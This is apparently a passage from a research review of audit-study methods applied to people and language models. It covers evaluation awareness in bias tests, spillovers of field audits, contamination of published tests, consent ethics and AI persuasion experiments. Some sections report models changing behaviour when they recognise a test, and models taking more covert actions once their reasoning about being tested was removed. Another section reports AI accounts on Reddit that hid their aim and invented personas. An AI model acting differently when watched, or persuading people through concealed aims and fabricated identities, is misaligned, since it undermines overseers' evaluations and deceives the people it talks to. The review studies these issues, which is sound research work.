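They decline to call this awareness of being tested. Training text may use more neutral pronouns where it discusses gender, and a model could copy that pattern without representing the request as a test. Asking for a pronoun also differs from asking for a word. Whatever the explanation, auditors have the same practical problem, because answers to prompts that resemble bias tests may not predict answers to ordinary prompts.

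Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, tested a method that social scientists use to hide the purpose of a question from the people answering it. They wrote short descriptions that varied several traits at once, so that no single trait stood out. Earlier research had found that people answer such questions more frankly than direct questions about prejudice. The researchers collected ratings from 11 models and about 500 people for each of four tasks. In one task, a landlord decides whether to invite an applicant to view a property, given the applicant's job, hobby, relationship, sexual orientation and gender.

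People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans, on a five-point scale. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had only learned to predict text, rated them 0.18 lower. The version further trained to follow instructions rated them 0.05 higher. The hiring audits attributed their results to post-training without this before-and-after comparison. The pattern does not hold for every model, since the base version of Mistral 7B already rated trans women 0.17 higher.

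In a separate test that asked models to choose between people when the text gave too little information to decide, all 11 models leaned towards stereotyped answers overall. Weeber and colleagues therefore suspect that words such as "trans" prompt the models to give approved answers learned in training, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, adding other details to a description does little to disguise a trait that it names outright. Most hiring audits signal the trait through applicants' names, which may be a weaker cue.

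### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model can call a request a test and still answer as usual, or change its answer without mentioning a test. To establish that recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to vary the evidence that a request is a test and compare the model's answers.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that favoured the good cause. Adding a line that told the model the prompt was part of an evaluation of its behaviour reduced this bias in almost every model tested. The bias nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

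Without the added line, most models seldom mentioned a test in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 did so about 5% of the time. Betley and colleagues argue that the original bias is unlikely to have come from models recognising the test without saying so, since telling a model what it had already worked out should change nothing. But the line may also have acted as a warning to be careful, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recognising a test.

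An auditor could estimate w, the gap when the model is watched, by adding the same line to half of the résumés in a hiring audit. A difference in the gap between the two halves would suggest that the model reacts to tests. If the gaps matched, the model might not react to tests, or it might have treated all the résumés as a test from the start.

Other researchers look for recognition inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. In every model, the best classifier separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, on the scale that Needham and colleagues used. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of recognising a test, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. The signal may not reflect recognition,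 because *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that such classifiers mostly respond to the structured layout of test questions and fail on free-form prompts.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they say they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that stating this had little effect. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites safety tests in which models took more covert actions after researchers removed the models' reasoning about being tested. Neither result comes from a hiring audit. In Vohra and Ravikiran's transparent rankings, the models ranked identical applications as ties in every set and nearly always identified the test, so there was no variation to show whether recognition caused the ties.

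### Remedies and their costs

Sending each target only one message removes the clue that exposed the mortgage study, but requires many more targets. In the earlier example with a 2-point gap and 10% of pairs discordant, a paired study needs 3,920 applications and an unpaired one 14,300. Suppose half the employers spot the pair and give both applicants the same answer. The paired study would then need about 7,800 applications, still far fewer than 14,300, but it would measure a gap of 1 point instead of 2, so the reason to send single messages is accuracy rather than statistical power.

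Balfe and colleagues recommend sending each target either one message or one from each group. They advise sending three or four only if the target often gets similar messages, the messages differ from each other, enough time passes between them and the senders don't compete. Researchers who send several should randomise the order. They can then compare only the first message each target received, as the mortgage study did, although this discards about three quarters of the data.

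Disguised sets make the comparison less obvious but add noise, because the differences that hide the test also affect the answers. Rotating the names cancels out these effects only over many prompts.

A placebo set keeps the disguise but removes the trait. It takes as much work to run as a real set and doesn't directly measure the gap, but it shows how often the method gives a false alarm, as it did for Vohra and Ravikiran's multiple-choice question about the purpose of a request. A placebo group would have helped the mortgage study too. If some officers had received four emails from different-sex couples and also stopped replying in the fourth week, repetition alone would have explained the drop.

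More realistic prompts can change the result greatly, though not always because they hide the test. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen résumés and told them not to discriminate. With a plain prompt, four open models showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap in one model reached 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Those gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

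The realistic prompt exposed a preference for Black candidates, when it should have exposed a prejudice against them if the models had been hiding one in the plain test. But Karvonen and Marks did not measure whether the models recognised the test, and the extra text could have weakened the instruction not to discriminate or changed how selective the models were. Adding realistic details may also be the wrong way to prevent recognition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in tests of misbehaviour by AI agents, awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. Assessing four identical résumés under different names would be an implausible task at any company.

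Asking about suspicion afterwards is easy, but the answers are hard to interpret. People may claim in hindsight to have suspected something, and those who ignored the original message may ignore the follow-up too. Asking also reveals the study. With models, the wording of the question can determine the answer. In one set of work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the motive was to measure its performance, but when Li and colleagues asked where the same transcripts came from, it attributed about 90% or more to a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a later answer also does not establish what the model recognised while it was working.

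This uncertainty makes it risky to correct a measured gap for recognition. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the rate at which models volunteered that they recognised the test as a lower limit on recognition, and the rate from multiple-choice answers as an upper limit. For disguised sets, those limits are 2% and 70%. If models treat everyone equally when they recognise the test, a measured gap of 1 point could mean a true gap of anywhere from 1.02 to 3.3 points. However, the false alarms in the placebo sets suggest that the upper limit on recognition is much too high.

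Dropping the targets who report suspicion can introduce a new bias. Suppose half of all officials read carefully and answer 80% of emails, while the rest answer 40%. No official prefers either group of senders, but the careful readers recognise 40% of one group's emails as tests and none of the other's. If researchers drop the recognised emails, the reply rate is 55% for the first group and 60% for the second, because only the first group has lost careful readers. It is safer to keep every target in the main result and report the estimate without the suspicious ones as a check.

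## Spillovers onto other applicants, the public and later studies

Tests can also affect people outside the study. A fictitious applicant may take an interview from a real one, and an official who learns of a test may start to distrust genuine constituents. A published test can spoil later tests if developers train their models on it.

### Competition for interviews

Interference occurs when one fictitious application changes the outcome of another, real or fictitious. *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?* (Phillips, 2019) examines how this distorts matched studies. An employer with one interview to offer gives it to the best applicant, so a strong rival reduces everyone else's chances. But a weak rival can hurt the others too, if the employer concludes that the advertisement is attracting poor candidates and posts it elsewhere.

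Let β be the effect of a Black name on the applicant's own chance of a callback, and s its effect on the chance of each other applicant for the same job. If every job receives equal numbers of Black and white names, a Black applicant always has one fewer Black rival than a white applicant does, so

measured gap = β − s

Suppose β is −5 percentage points. If a Black name also makes the employer less interested in the other applicants, s might be −1, and the measured gap would be −4. If the name instead frees an interview slot for someone else, s might be +1, and the measured gap would be −6.

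Phillips could not measure s for race, because most studies send each job a fixed mix of names. But seven earlier experiments had also randomised another trait separately for each applicant, such as neighbourhood in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, so some jobs got stronger sets of applicants than others. In Phillips's 2017 draft, improving an applicant's own trait by one standard deviation raised their callback rate by 2.0 percentage points. The same improvement in all the rival test applicants also raised it, by 0.7 points, which implies that matched studies tend to understate discrimination. In the published version, Phillips estimates that correcting for this raises measured discrimination by 30% on average.

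The 30% figure is much less certain than the existence of the spillover. It depends on the assumption that race affects rivals in the same proportion as neighbourhood or personality does, which cannot be tested with these data. Only two of the seven experiments individually showed a statistically significant spillover, and Kline and Walters found no sign of one in their Mexican data.

Competition between matched applicants matters most when few other people apply. If the two are the only good candidates and the employer has time for one interview, even a slight preference decides who gets it, although either might have got it by applying alone.

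Researchers can remove this bias by sending each employer one application, or by drawing each name independently so that the mix of names varies from job to job. Sending several applications is still common. For example, in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent four applications to each of 9,220 American job advertisements.

Drawing names independently does not protect real applicants. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, employers contacted about 20,000 fictitious applicants. Real applicants lost a few days if the employer then called the next candidate, but somebody may have lost an interview if it had already rejected everyone else. The number of applicants also affects hiring and wages. *Labor Market Tightness and Hiring Outcomes* (2026) reports that Austrian firms with more applicants filled vacancies faster and paid lower starting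 wages. But those applicants could take the jobs, so a few fictitious ones who drop out should have much less effect.

### Software that ranks applicants

Some screening software scores each application separately and compares the score with a fixed cut-off. A fictitious application then doesn't affect anyone else until a recruiter sees the results. But if the software forwards only the 20 highest-ranked applicants, every fictitious applicant on the list pushes a real one off it.

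Ranking can also exaggerate the gap that researchers are trying to measure. Suppose they send eight equally good applications, four with white names and four with Black names, to an employer whose software selects the top 20 applicants. The software scores the applications with white names 0.01 points higher, and 16 real applicants score higher than all eight. The four applications with white names take the last four places and the four with Black names are rejected, so the gap for that job is 100 percentage points. If the researchers had sent only one application, it would have ranked 17th under either name and been selected.

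The same problem arises when a language model compares several people in one prompt. In FairFund-Bench, four claimants share $10,000. If a model gives Emily $90 more than an equal share, the other three receive an average of $30 less than an equal share, so the average gap between Emily and the others is $120.

The test could also affect real applicants after it ends. If a vendor trains its software on which applicants accept interviews, fictitious applicants who never reply might lower the scores of real people with similar résumés.

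### What happened after the audit of British MPs

In November and December 2020, researchers at King's College London sent two emails to each of the 650 members of the House of Commons (Campbell and Bolet 2022, *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness*). The emails came from invented constituents who were worried about the economic effects of the pandemic and asked what the MP's party would do. The researchers randomised the sender's sex, ethnicity, occupation and party. The university's ethics committee at first wanted MPs to have the chance to refuse in advance, but it accepted instead a message afterwards that revealed the experiment and let them withdraw their data.

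After that message, 161 MPs (25%) withdrew. *Introduction to symposium. Experiments with politicians* (2022) records complaints from MPs and the Speaker of the House in March 2021. Critics objected to the deception and to the use of staff time during a pandemic.

In *Ethics audits in cross-national research*, Pedersen, Louwerse and Zittel report that teams in Germany and the Netherlands ran the same experiment without telling the politicians afterwards, and met no backlash. The German and Dutch politicians received similar emails, so the British backlash probably came from the disclosure. A Danish researcher cancelled a fourth version because the ethics board would allow the use of data only from politicians who opted in.

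Nobody appears to have measured whether MPs answered fewer genuine constituents after receiving the test emails. Campbell and Bolet report reply rates only for the test emails themselves. Of the MPs who stayed in the study, 74% replied, but most of them only asked for a postal address. The experiment could not have detected a later change in how MPs treated the public, because every office received test emails, leaving none for comparison.

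Bischof, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Advantages, Challenges and Limitations of Audit Experiments with Constituents*, interviewed students who had worked for MPs and learned that offices give a full answer only once they have confirmed that the writer lives in the constituency. An office could plausibly make these checks stricter after a test, and genuine constituents would then have to wait longer.

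Even a tiny effect could add up. Suppose a study reaches 7,000 offices, about as many as Kreps and Kriner's did, and each office then answers one fewer of its next 100 genuine messages. The public would lose 7,000 replies, more than the roughly 5,300 that Kreps and Kriner's invented constituents received. The effect would also be very hard to detect. Researchers would need about 38,000 messages to tested offices and as many to untested ones to have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the reply rate from 60% to 59%.

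A target that learns about a test can also start treating people better. Tenant Turner removed the setting that blocked voucher holders after fair-housing groups tested its software. When a detection spillover benefits the public, it is a reason to run tests and publish the results.

More evidence comes from the laboratory, where economists worry that deceiving participants makes them suspicious of later studies. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* found no such harm when researchers misled people about a study's purpose. But those participants knew they were in a study, so the result is weak evidence of how officials react when they discover that a constituent was invented.

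### Tests that models have already seen

Tests run directly on a model take no interviews from applicants and no time from officials. Publishing the tests can still affect later research, because developers may train models on the prompts, either deliberately or by collecting them accidentally with other web text. Lukk suggests this as one reason why models split money equally between identical appeals. Models may also have been trained on the names used in these tests, since Bertrand and Mullainathan's list has been public for more than 20 years. A newer model's good result on a published test may therefore reflect training on the test as well as the model's ordinary behaviour.

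Researchers can separate the two by writing new prompts in the same way as the old ones. They should first give both sets to an older model, trained before the test came out, to check that the sets are comparable. Suppose the older model shows a gap of 3 points on each:

| Model | Gap on published prompts | Gap on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Newer | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The newer model has improved by 1 point on prompts it has never seen. The other 1.5 points of its improvement on the published prompts come from preparation for the test. If the gap on the new prompts had also fallen to 0.5, real applicants would probably benefit, even if the developer had trained on the test.

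The new prompts work only while they stay out of training data. Researchers can publish their method with a few sample prompts and keep the rest private, but then other researchers cannot check every prompt. Running the test through a company's own service also reveals the prompts to that company.

People can prepare for tests too. British MPs and their staff now know that researchers may invent constituents, so a later audit of the same offices will measure how they behave after a scandal. Bischof and colleagues describe officials as a common pool resource, like a fishery. Each study uses up some of the officials' patience and trust, leaving less for other researchers.

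### Measuring spillovers in two stages

A two-stage design provides the untested offices that the British study lacked. Researchers first randomly assign areas or organisations to different densities of tests, including none. Within each area or organisation, they then randomly choose which cases to test. The outcome comes from the cases they did not test:

spillover at density p = E[Y for untested cases at density p] − E[Y at density 0]

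The outcome could be whether a real constituent gets a reply. In a study of MPs, researchers could send test emails to half the offices and none to the rest, then have real constituents write to all of them.

Phillips considers a simpler version of this design for housing, which uses only Black names and randomly assigns each landlord to receive one application or four. It would take about 20,000 applications. It would show whether test applications affect one another, but not what happens to real applicants, because researchers cannot see their results.

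An AI screening vendor can see them. Suppose a vendor that serves 300 employers agrees to take part. Researchers randomly assign 100 employers to receive no tests, 100 to a low density and 100 to a high density. At each employer in the low and high groups, they randomly choose half of the job postings. They then add one test application for every 100 genuine ones at the low density, and five for every 100 at the high density. The vendor reports what share of the genuine applicants its software forwarded to a recruiter. The results for the high-density group might look like this:

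| Genuine applicants | Share forwarded |
|---|---|
| Employers with no tests | 20.0% |
| High-density employers, postings without tests | 19.8% |
| High-density employers, postings with tests | 18.9% |

No test applicant competed for the postings in the second row, so competition cannot explain the fall of 0.2 points. The vendor or the employers may have noticed the tests and tightened their checks for fake applications, which flagged some real applicants. The further fall of 0.9 points in the last row is the effect of competition. It is roughly the fall we would expect if the software had a fixed number of places and the test applicants were as strong as the real ones.

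The number of employers limits how small an effect such a study can detect. Suppose the yearly change in employers' forwarding rates has a standard deviation of 2 points for reasons unrelated to the tests. A comparison of 100 employers with 100 others then has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.8 points. It would probably detect the total fall of 1.1 points at tested postings but would usually miss the fall of 0.2 points.

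The problem is harder when employers share software. If the vendor notices the tests and changes its model for every client, employers that received no tests are affected too, so comparing them with tested employers won't reveal the change. Researchers could instead randomise which months contain tests, or spread the study across several vendors, though few vendors may agree.

The effect of competition is easier to measure, and measuring it need not affect any real applicant. The vendor can save a set of genuine applications, run it through a frozen copy of the software with and without the test applications, and count the genuine applicants who lose a place. Pymetrics ran data on past applicants through hundreds of its models at the request of Bommasani and colleagues, so a willing vendor could do this.

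### Deception, consent and unpaid work

Bischof and colleagues cite American Political Science Association guidance that distinguishes four kinds of deception. Researchers can mislead people about who they are, what they are doing, why they are doing it, or the state of the world. An email from an invented constituent involves at least the first three. Office staff who respond to it also do work that helps no constituent.

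Defenders argue that asking for consent would spoil the results. Pedersen and colleagues expect that the legislators who agreed to take part would mostly be responsive ones. Campbell and Bolet add that people with public power should expect scrutiny. They also point to the good that audits have done. In a study for the British government, 10.7% of applicants with white names got a positive response, compared with 6.2% of those with ethnic minority names. David Cameron, then prime minister, cited it in 2015 to promote removing names from job applications.

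The argument from power is weaker for the caseworkers who answer MPs' mail. Campbell and Bolet treated MPs as the subjects and regret not fully considering how caseworkers would feel. The argument is weaker still for private citizens, such as the Reddit users whom researchers exposed to AI-written arguments without telling them.

The burden of one study can be small. Bischof and colleagues learned that an MP's office receives about 100 items a day, so two short emails add little. But many researchers study the same few hundred politicians, and language models have made it almost free to write thousands of different emails, so cost limits the size of a study less than it once did.

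Butler and Desposato (2022) argue in *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies* that researchers should compensate for that burden by donating time or money to the communities their study might affect. Researchers would register the donation in advance and show evidence of it when they publish. The requirement is meant to discourage studies that are too large or not worth doing. As a rough illustration, if each of the 5,300 replies in Kreps and Kriner's experiment took ten minutes, offices spent about 880 hours on them. At $30 an hour, the donation would be about $26,500.

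Bischof and colleagues object that such a rule would favour wealthy universities, and they prefer stricter ethical review. A donation would also do little for constituents whose own emails went unanswered, or for office staff's trust in later emails from strangers.

Some researchers have tried to reduce the deception. In *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?* (2021), Landgrave sent American state legislative offices an openly academic request to complete a survey, and offered to donate to a scholarship fund in return. Some offices were told the fund was for Hispanic students, and others only that it was for students. Landgrave also randomised whether the donation would be made in the legislator's name or anonymously. The offices discriminated against Hispanics, but less when they expected their behaviour to become public.

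This design needs no invented constituent, and the legislators know they are dealing with a researcher. But Bischof and colleagues point out that a legislator may treat a survey request differently from a constituent's letter. An office that passes up a donation to Hispanic students might still help a Hispanic constituent who needs it.

Bischof and colleagues kept their emails realistic by recruiting real constituents to send them. The 291 voters sent 102 MPs 624 emails expressing opinions they held, and the replies went to people who could use them. But recruitment was slow, and some MPs received ten emails while others received two. The method is also less suited to measuring racial discrimination, because researchers cannot randomise a real person's race or name. Campbell and Bolet considered using real constituents for their own study and calculated that they would need 1,300 people,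 many of whom would have had to pretend to be someone else.

In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) told employers that the résumés they were rating were hypothetical. The employers had a reason to rate them because the researchers used the ratings to match each employer with real job seekers, so dishonest ratings would lead to worse matches. This design avoids deception and wasted interviews, but it reaches only employers who agree to take part, and they know that researchers are studying their choices.

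Consent is less of a problem when a study tests software from a willing vendor. The vendor can agree in advance without changing the result, as long as it freezes the software first and does not tell recruiters which applications are fictitious.

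## Field tests and laboratory evaluations of persuasion

Most research on whether AI can change people's minds uses paid participants who have agreed to take part. This makes consent simpler than in an audit, but the participants have conversations they might never have had otherwise.

### The usual laboratory design

Researchers often recruit people through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in studies. Each participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign some participants to chat with a model told to argue for the statement, and others to chat with a model about something unrelated, such as recycling. Everyone then rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, which researchers usually adjust for the first rating to make the estimate more precise.

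Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 people and 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) further than a fixed message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Smithsonian magazine reports that the most persuasive chatbots gave people a lot of facts, but that those giving the most information also made the most inaccurate claims.

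Other experiments have changed participants' views of candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one with more than 2,000 participants. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her.

Models can also persuade people of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. But telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

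### AI against expert persuaders

The results of comparing chatbots with human persuaders depend on what the humans are allowed to do. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. The chats could last more than eight minutes, so any advantage for the chatbots could come partly from the extra time.

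In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had both AI and human persuaders hold typed conversations with strangers, who were not told whether they were talking to a human. Conversations about British policy typically lasted 14 minutes. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale.

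| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The result is strong evidence about typed conversation but weaker evidence about the in-person conversations canvassers usually have.

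In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

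### Signing a real petition

A change in a rating does not necessarily lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A model, instructed not to reveal its aim, then tried to persuade them to sign it. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

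Participants who said they wanted to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who finished every step. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment also used different prompts and some different petitions, so the difference between the two results is not a measure of progress in AI.

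The signatures were real, but participants earned about £12 an hour and had to talk to the model to complete the study. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get so much attention outside a paid survey. Signing also takes little effort, so the result may not carry over to voting or giving large sums.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The second had eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

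These correlations are weak evidence on their own. With 15 versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies, from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also raised the signing rate by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, which leaves little variation for attitudes to explain. And because the correlations compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

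The results for particular strategies are more convincing. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies produced the largest increase. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. A laboratory evaluation that measures only attitudes could therefore miss a chatbot's ability to get supporters to act.

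### Inviting Reddit users to talk

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested chatbots on unpaid volunteers. Working with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, they invited about 7,400 users who had recently had a toxic comment removed to talk to a chatbot between August 2023 and April 2024. Of these, 893 (about 12%) agreed. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation.

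When the invitation mentioned the removed comment, 20% of users agreed to take part. In a later version, the researchers asked more generally about how users behaved on Reddit, and only 9% agreed. In the later conversations, however, the share in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%. The researchers had also changed the chatbots' instructions, so the new invitation may not be the only reason for these improvements.

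Over the following month, the chatbots had no significant effect on how toxic the users' comments were or on how many of them moderators removed. One possible reason is that the conversations went best with people who had little bad behaviour to change. Users who had been more toxic before the study were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

This result does not contradict the laboratory findings. Foote and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete. They tried to change a habit, which is probably harder than changing an opinion about one policy, and did not measure attitudes. The study could also have missed a useful improvement. If the 340 participants who had no conversation were the control group, and half of them had another comment removed, the minimum detectable effect would be nearly 10 percentage points.

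### The undisclosed experiment on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments under 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView without asking for consent. In this Reddit community of almost four million people, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments they find convincing. The researchers used accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' summary of the results, models wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

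The researchers randomly assigned each post to receive one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies, based only on the post, earned a delta 17% of the time. Personalised replies, which also drew on a model's guesses about the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, earned one 18% of the time. Replies from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas earned one 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for comments by human users.

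The comparison with humans is the best-known result and the least secure, because the researchers did not randomly assign any posts to human writers. The 3% figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote only a quick line. The AI submitted the best of 16 attempts, and only to posts that did not require recent knowledge. *Can AI Change Your View?* also compares the AI with individual users who commented often, and places the generic and personalised replies above at least 98% of them. This comparison is fairer but still not randomised.

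The researchers also dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If a convincing reply made authors more or less likely to delete their posts, this would bias the results, though probably not enough to explain the whole gap. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if it had earned none on the deleted posts, its rate would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

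A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion. Users may award one for an interesting argument, or out of courtesy on a site where they are expected to give them, and nobody checked whether they still held their new views a week later. Some comments relied on lies. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. If such a comment won a delta, the invented experience may have been what persuaded the reader.

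The moderators learned of the experiment afterwards and told the community in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that they complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. They also asked the university to block publication, but it replied that it had no power to do so and that the risks were minimal compared with the value of the findings. The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rule against AI-written comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. According to 404 Media, Reddit said it was making formal legal demands of the researchers.

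One critic, Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans on the forum. Losing that trust would be a detection spillover. It would also affect later research there, since users who suspect that any comment could be a bot's may award fewer deltas to everyone.

### Disclosing the intent to persuade

A covert test cannot show how people would respond if they knew who was trying to persuade them and why. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, varied this directly. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned participants to three kinds of disclosure:

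| What participants were told | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI or the chatbot's aim | 12.6 points |
| That the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had almost no effect, probably because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Even without the label, at least 98% of participants said so afterwards. Disclosing the chatbot's aim cut the change by half, but it also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide that aim, so some of the reduction may be a reaction to the secrecy.

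The figures in the table compare each group's ratings before and after the conversation. The study had no group without persuasion, so the 12.6 points may include changes that would have happened anyway. The difference between the groups is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies where chatbots had been persuasive before, and participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. In a real campaign, some people who learned the chatbot's aim would presumably not reply, so disclosure could reduce its influence by more than half.

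These results do not show what disclosure would have done on r/ChangeMyView. Its users ask for counterarguments, and the rules require every direct reply to challenge the original post, so they already knew that the writer wanted to change their mind. But they did not know that the writer was a machine with an invented life story, and learning that might have mattered more there than in a laboratory where nearly everyone had already guessed.

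### From one conversation to a whole population

Even a very persuasive chatbot has little influence if few people talk to it. The average effect of one round of conversations on a target population is roughly

exposure × engagement × effect per conversation × persistence

Exposure is the share of the population the chatbot reaches, and engagement is the share of those people who have a real conversation with it. Persistence is the share of the effect that remains when it matters, for instance on election day. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, similarly distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it.

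Exposure and engagement are both close to 100% in a laboratory but can be far lower in a campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters responded.

Suppose a campaign has working phone numbers for 80% of voters and 1.7% of those respond. Suppose each conversation moves opinion by 12.9 points, as the AI did in the comparison with expert persuaders, and 40% of the effect remains after a month. The average effect on all voters would then be 0.8 × 0.017 × 12.9 × 0.4, or about 0.07 points on the 100-point scale. Even this may be too high, since a voter who sends one reply has not had a 14-minute conversation. It could also be too low, because the people who respond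 may be easier to persuade than the average study participant, and a campaign can text them more than once.

Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion should have shown up in the midterm results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence than the response rate, because many other things affect elections and polling errors, and AI-generated advertisements differ from conversations with a chatbot. A shift of a tenth of a point would also be undetectable in an election result.

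*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, as in a laboratory study.

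The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

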